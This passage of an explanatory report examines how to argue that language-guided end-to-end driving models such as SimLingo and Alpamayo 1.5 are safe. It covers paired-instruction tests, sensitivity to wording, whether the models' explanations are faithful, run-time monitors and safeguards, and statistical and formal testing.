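The improvement did not carry over well to the tests by You and colleagues. They gave each model two conflicting but feasible instructions in the same starting situation, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left will satisfy one of them without following either. SimLingo fully completed 30 of 384 drives, but it completed both drives in only 2 of 192 pairs. By a looser criterion, it succeeded in 36 per cent of pairs. These tests are more demanding than those of Renz and colleagues because the model must complete the manoeuvre, not just plan it. Still,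 the developers could not use their own result to claim that SimLingo reliably follows instructions elsewhere.

Safe driving does not fill this gap either. Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, finished all 60 short drives in reconstructions of real streets without colliding or leaving the road, but it never completed both instructions in a pair.

### An input space made of words

For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins could describe the input space by listing roads, weather, light and image formats, but free text has no comparable list. Each instruction in the paired tests came in three wordings with the same meaning. SimLingo succeeded on two pairs, both only with the first wording, and no model completed a pair under all three wordings. Each drive ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, but a developer cannot assume that a test of one wording covers the others.

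General-purpose language models make the problem worse. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* examines Talk2Drive, a system that transcribes a passenger's speech and lets a language model choose a driving command. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models. The fastest model averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres, and the slowest once took 105 seconds. Newer models have since replaced all four.

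In one test, a speaker asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The transcription came back empty, and the language model chose to change to the left lane. The researchers could locate the problem because Talk2Drive stores the text between its two stages. They could not have traced the cause much further, because buyers of a general-purpose model, such as car makers, control neither its training data nor its design. The "cause" column would often contain only "unknown weakness of the supplied model", and the countermeasures would have to be further training, instructions to the model or safeguards around it.

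The supplier may also change the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that the system owner may not control such updates, so developers cannot assume that the model they tested is the one in use. A safety monitor could help catch these changes, but the safety argument for Talk2Drive leaves that goal incomplete because it is unclear how the monitor would work.

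### Checking the model's explanations

The commentary looks like a replacement for the missing detector output. If the model writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether there is a pedestrian and whether the planned path slows down. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) made these checks by hand for 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they did not match the scene. In one, a vehicle described as ahead was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 were contradicted by the planned path.

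Contradictions were a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 contradictory paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. But even a monitor that detected every contradiction perfectly and stopped the car each time would have made 19 unnecessary stops and missed two of the nine unsafe paths. The best automatic monitor, which compares the path with the lanes on a map, detected contradictions well but not perfectly. It also works only when the explanation is reliable, and in this study people judged whether it was.

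A correct explanation may have little to do with why the model chose its path. SimLingo learned its commentary from text that its developers generated from the logic of a rule-based driving program, so its commentary can describe that program's reasons instead of the model's own. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the connection in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by rewriting the explanations of four other models before those models produced a path. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

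For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the text's meaning shifted the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected the path more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA's path still went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155. Text and path can therefore agree without the text determining the path. Alpamayo 1.5's low agreement may be partly due to the measurement, which used the sideways position of the path's endpoint. On a curved road, a car that stays in its lane also ends up to one side.

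The evidence conflicts on whether Alpamayo 1.5's explanations affect its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that inserted explanations, even ones as contradictory as emergency braking and rapid acceleration, had no measurable influence on its path. Until researchers resolve this, developers can use explanations to find suspicious cases, but have little basis for treating them as the cause of the car's behaviour.

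### Surrounding the model with conventional safeguards

Developers can avoid much of the problem by having the model propose a path and a separate system decide whether the car may follow it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, predicts that practical systems will need such run-time mechanisms and notes that developers can add them without giving up end-to-end learning. *VLM-CASE* (2026) finds that none of the language-based driving architectures it reviews has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

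Car makers seem to be moving in this direction. GM's *Compound AI* proposes keeping end-to-end learning while reintroducing structure where it matters most. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety and performance at scale. Both companies are describing their own designs, and neither statement includes a measurement of how much a safeguard helps.

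SimLingo's planned points are a convenient place for such a check, but rejecting paths that lead to a pedestrian requires the pedestrian's position. This usually has to come from a separate detector, preferably one that uses a different sensor. The detector has a defined output, so developers can analyse its misses, their causes and countermeasures as in the earlier cases. They then need to show only that the safeguard catches the driving model's dangerous errors and leaves enough time to stop, rather than explain every error the model makes.

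### Narrower conditions and broader tests

Developers can also restrict the model's inputs. For SimLingo, replacing free text with a short menu of commands would remove much of the uncertainty about language. Renz and colleagues found that the model drove about equally well with simple navigation commands (a score of 86) and GPS points (85). The restriction might therefore reduce driving performance only slightly, though passengers would lose much of the flexibility that is a reason for using a language model. The model would still have to handle the same variety of images.

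Limits on visual conditions may have to differ between driving scenarios. *When and How Severely* (2026) finds that no single threshold for image noise suits all of them. The scenarios that tolerate the most noise do not have the fewest severe failures, so a limit based only on average error could permit driving where mistakes are most dangerous.

With no detector to analyse, developers may rely more on statistical testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a shift towards statistical inference and comparison with existing systems. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, public evidence for end-to-end driving already consists mainly of benchmark scores. SimLingo succeeded on 67 per cent of 220 short simulated routes, which was then the best result on that benchmark. That figure counts against a claim that the model is "sufficiently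 safe to use", and it does not show developers what to fix. Even with better scores, there would still be doubts about whether the tests represent real driving conditions.

Mathematical bounds can cover some of the conditions between tests. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) calculates the range of steering commands that an end-to-end network can produce under a disturbance of any strength up to a chosen limit. If the whole range is safe, the network's command is safe at every strength up to that limit, including those nobody tested. The method then uses the car's dynamics to relate the bound for a single image to continuous driving. The bound is stronger evidence than a sample of tests for the disturbances it includes, but someone still has to choose those disturbances, and a bound on image disturbances does not cover a new wording of an instruction.
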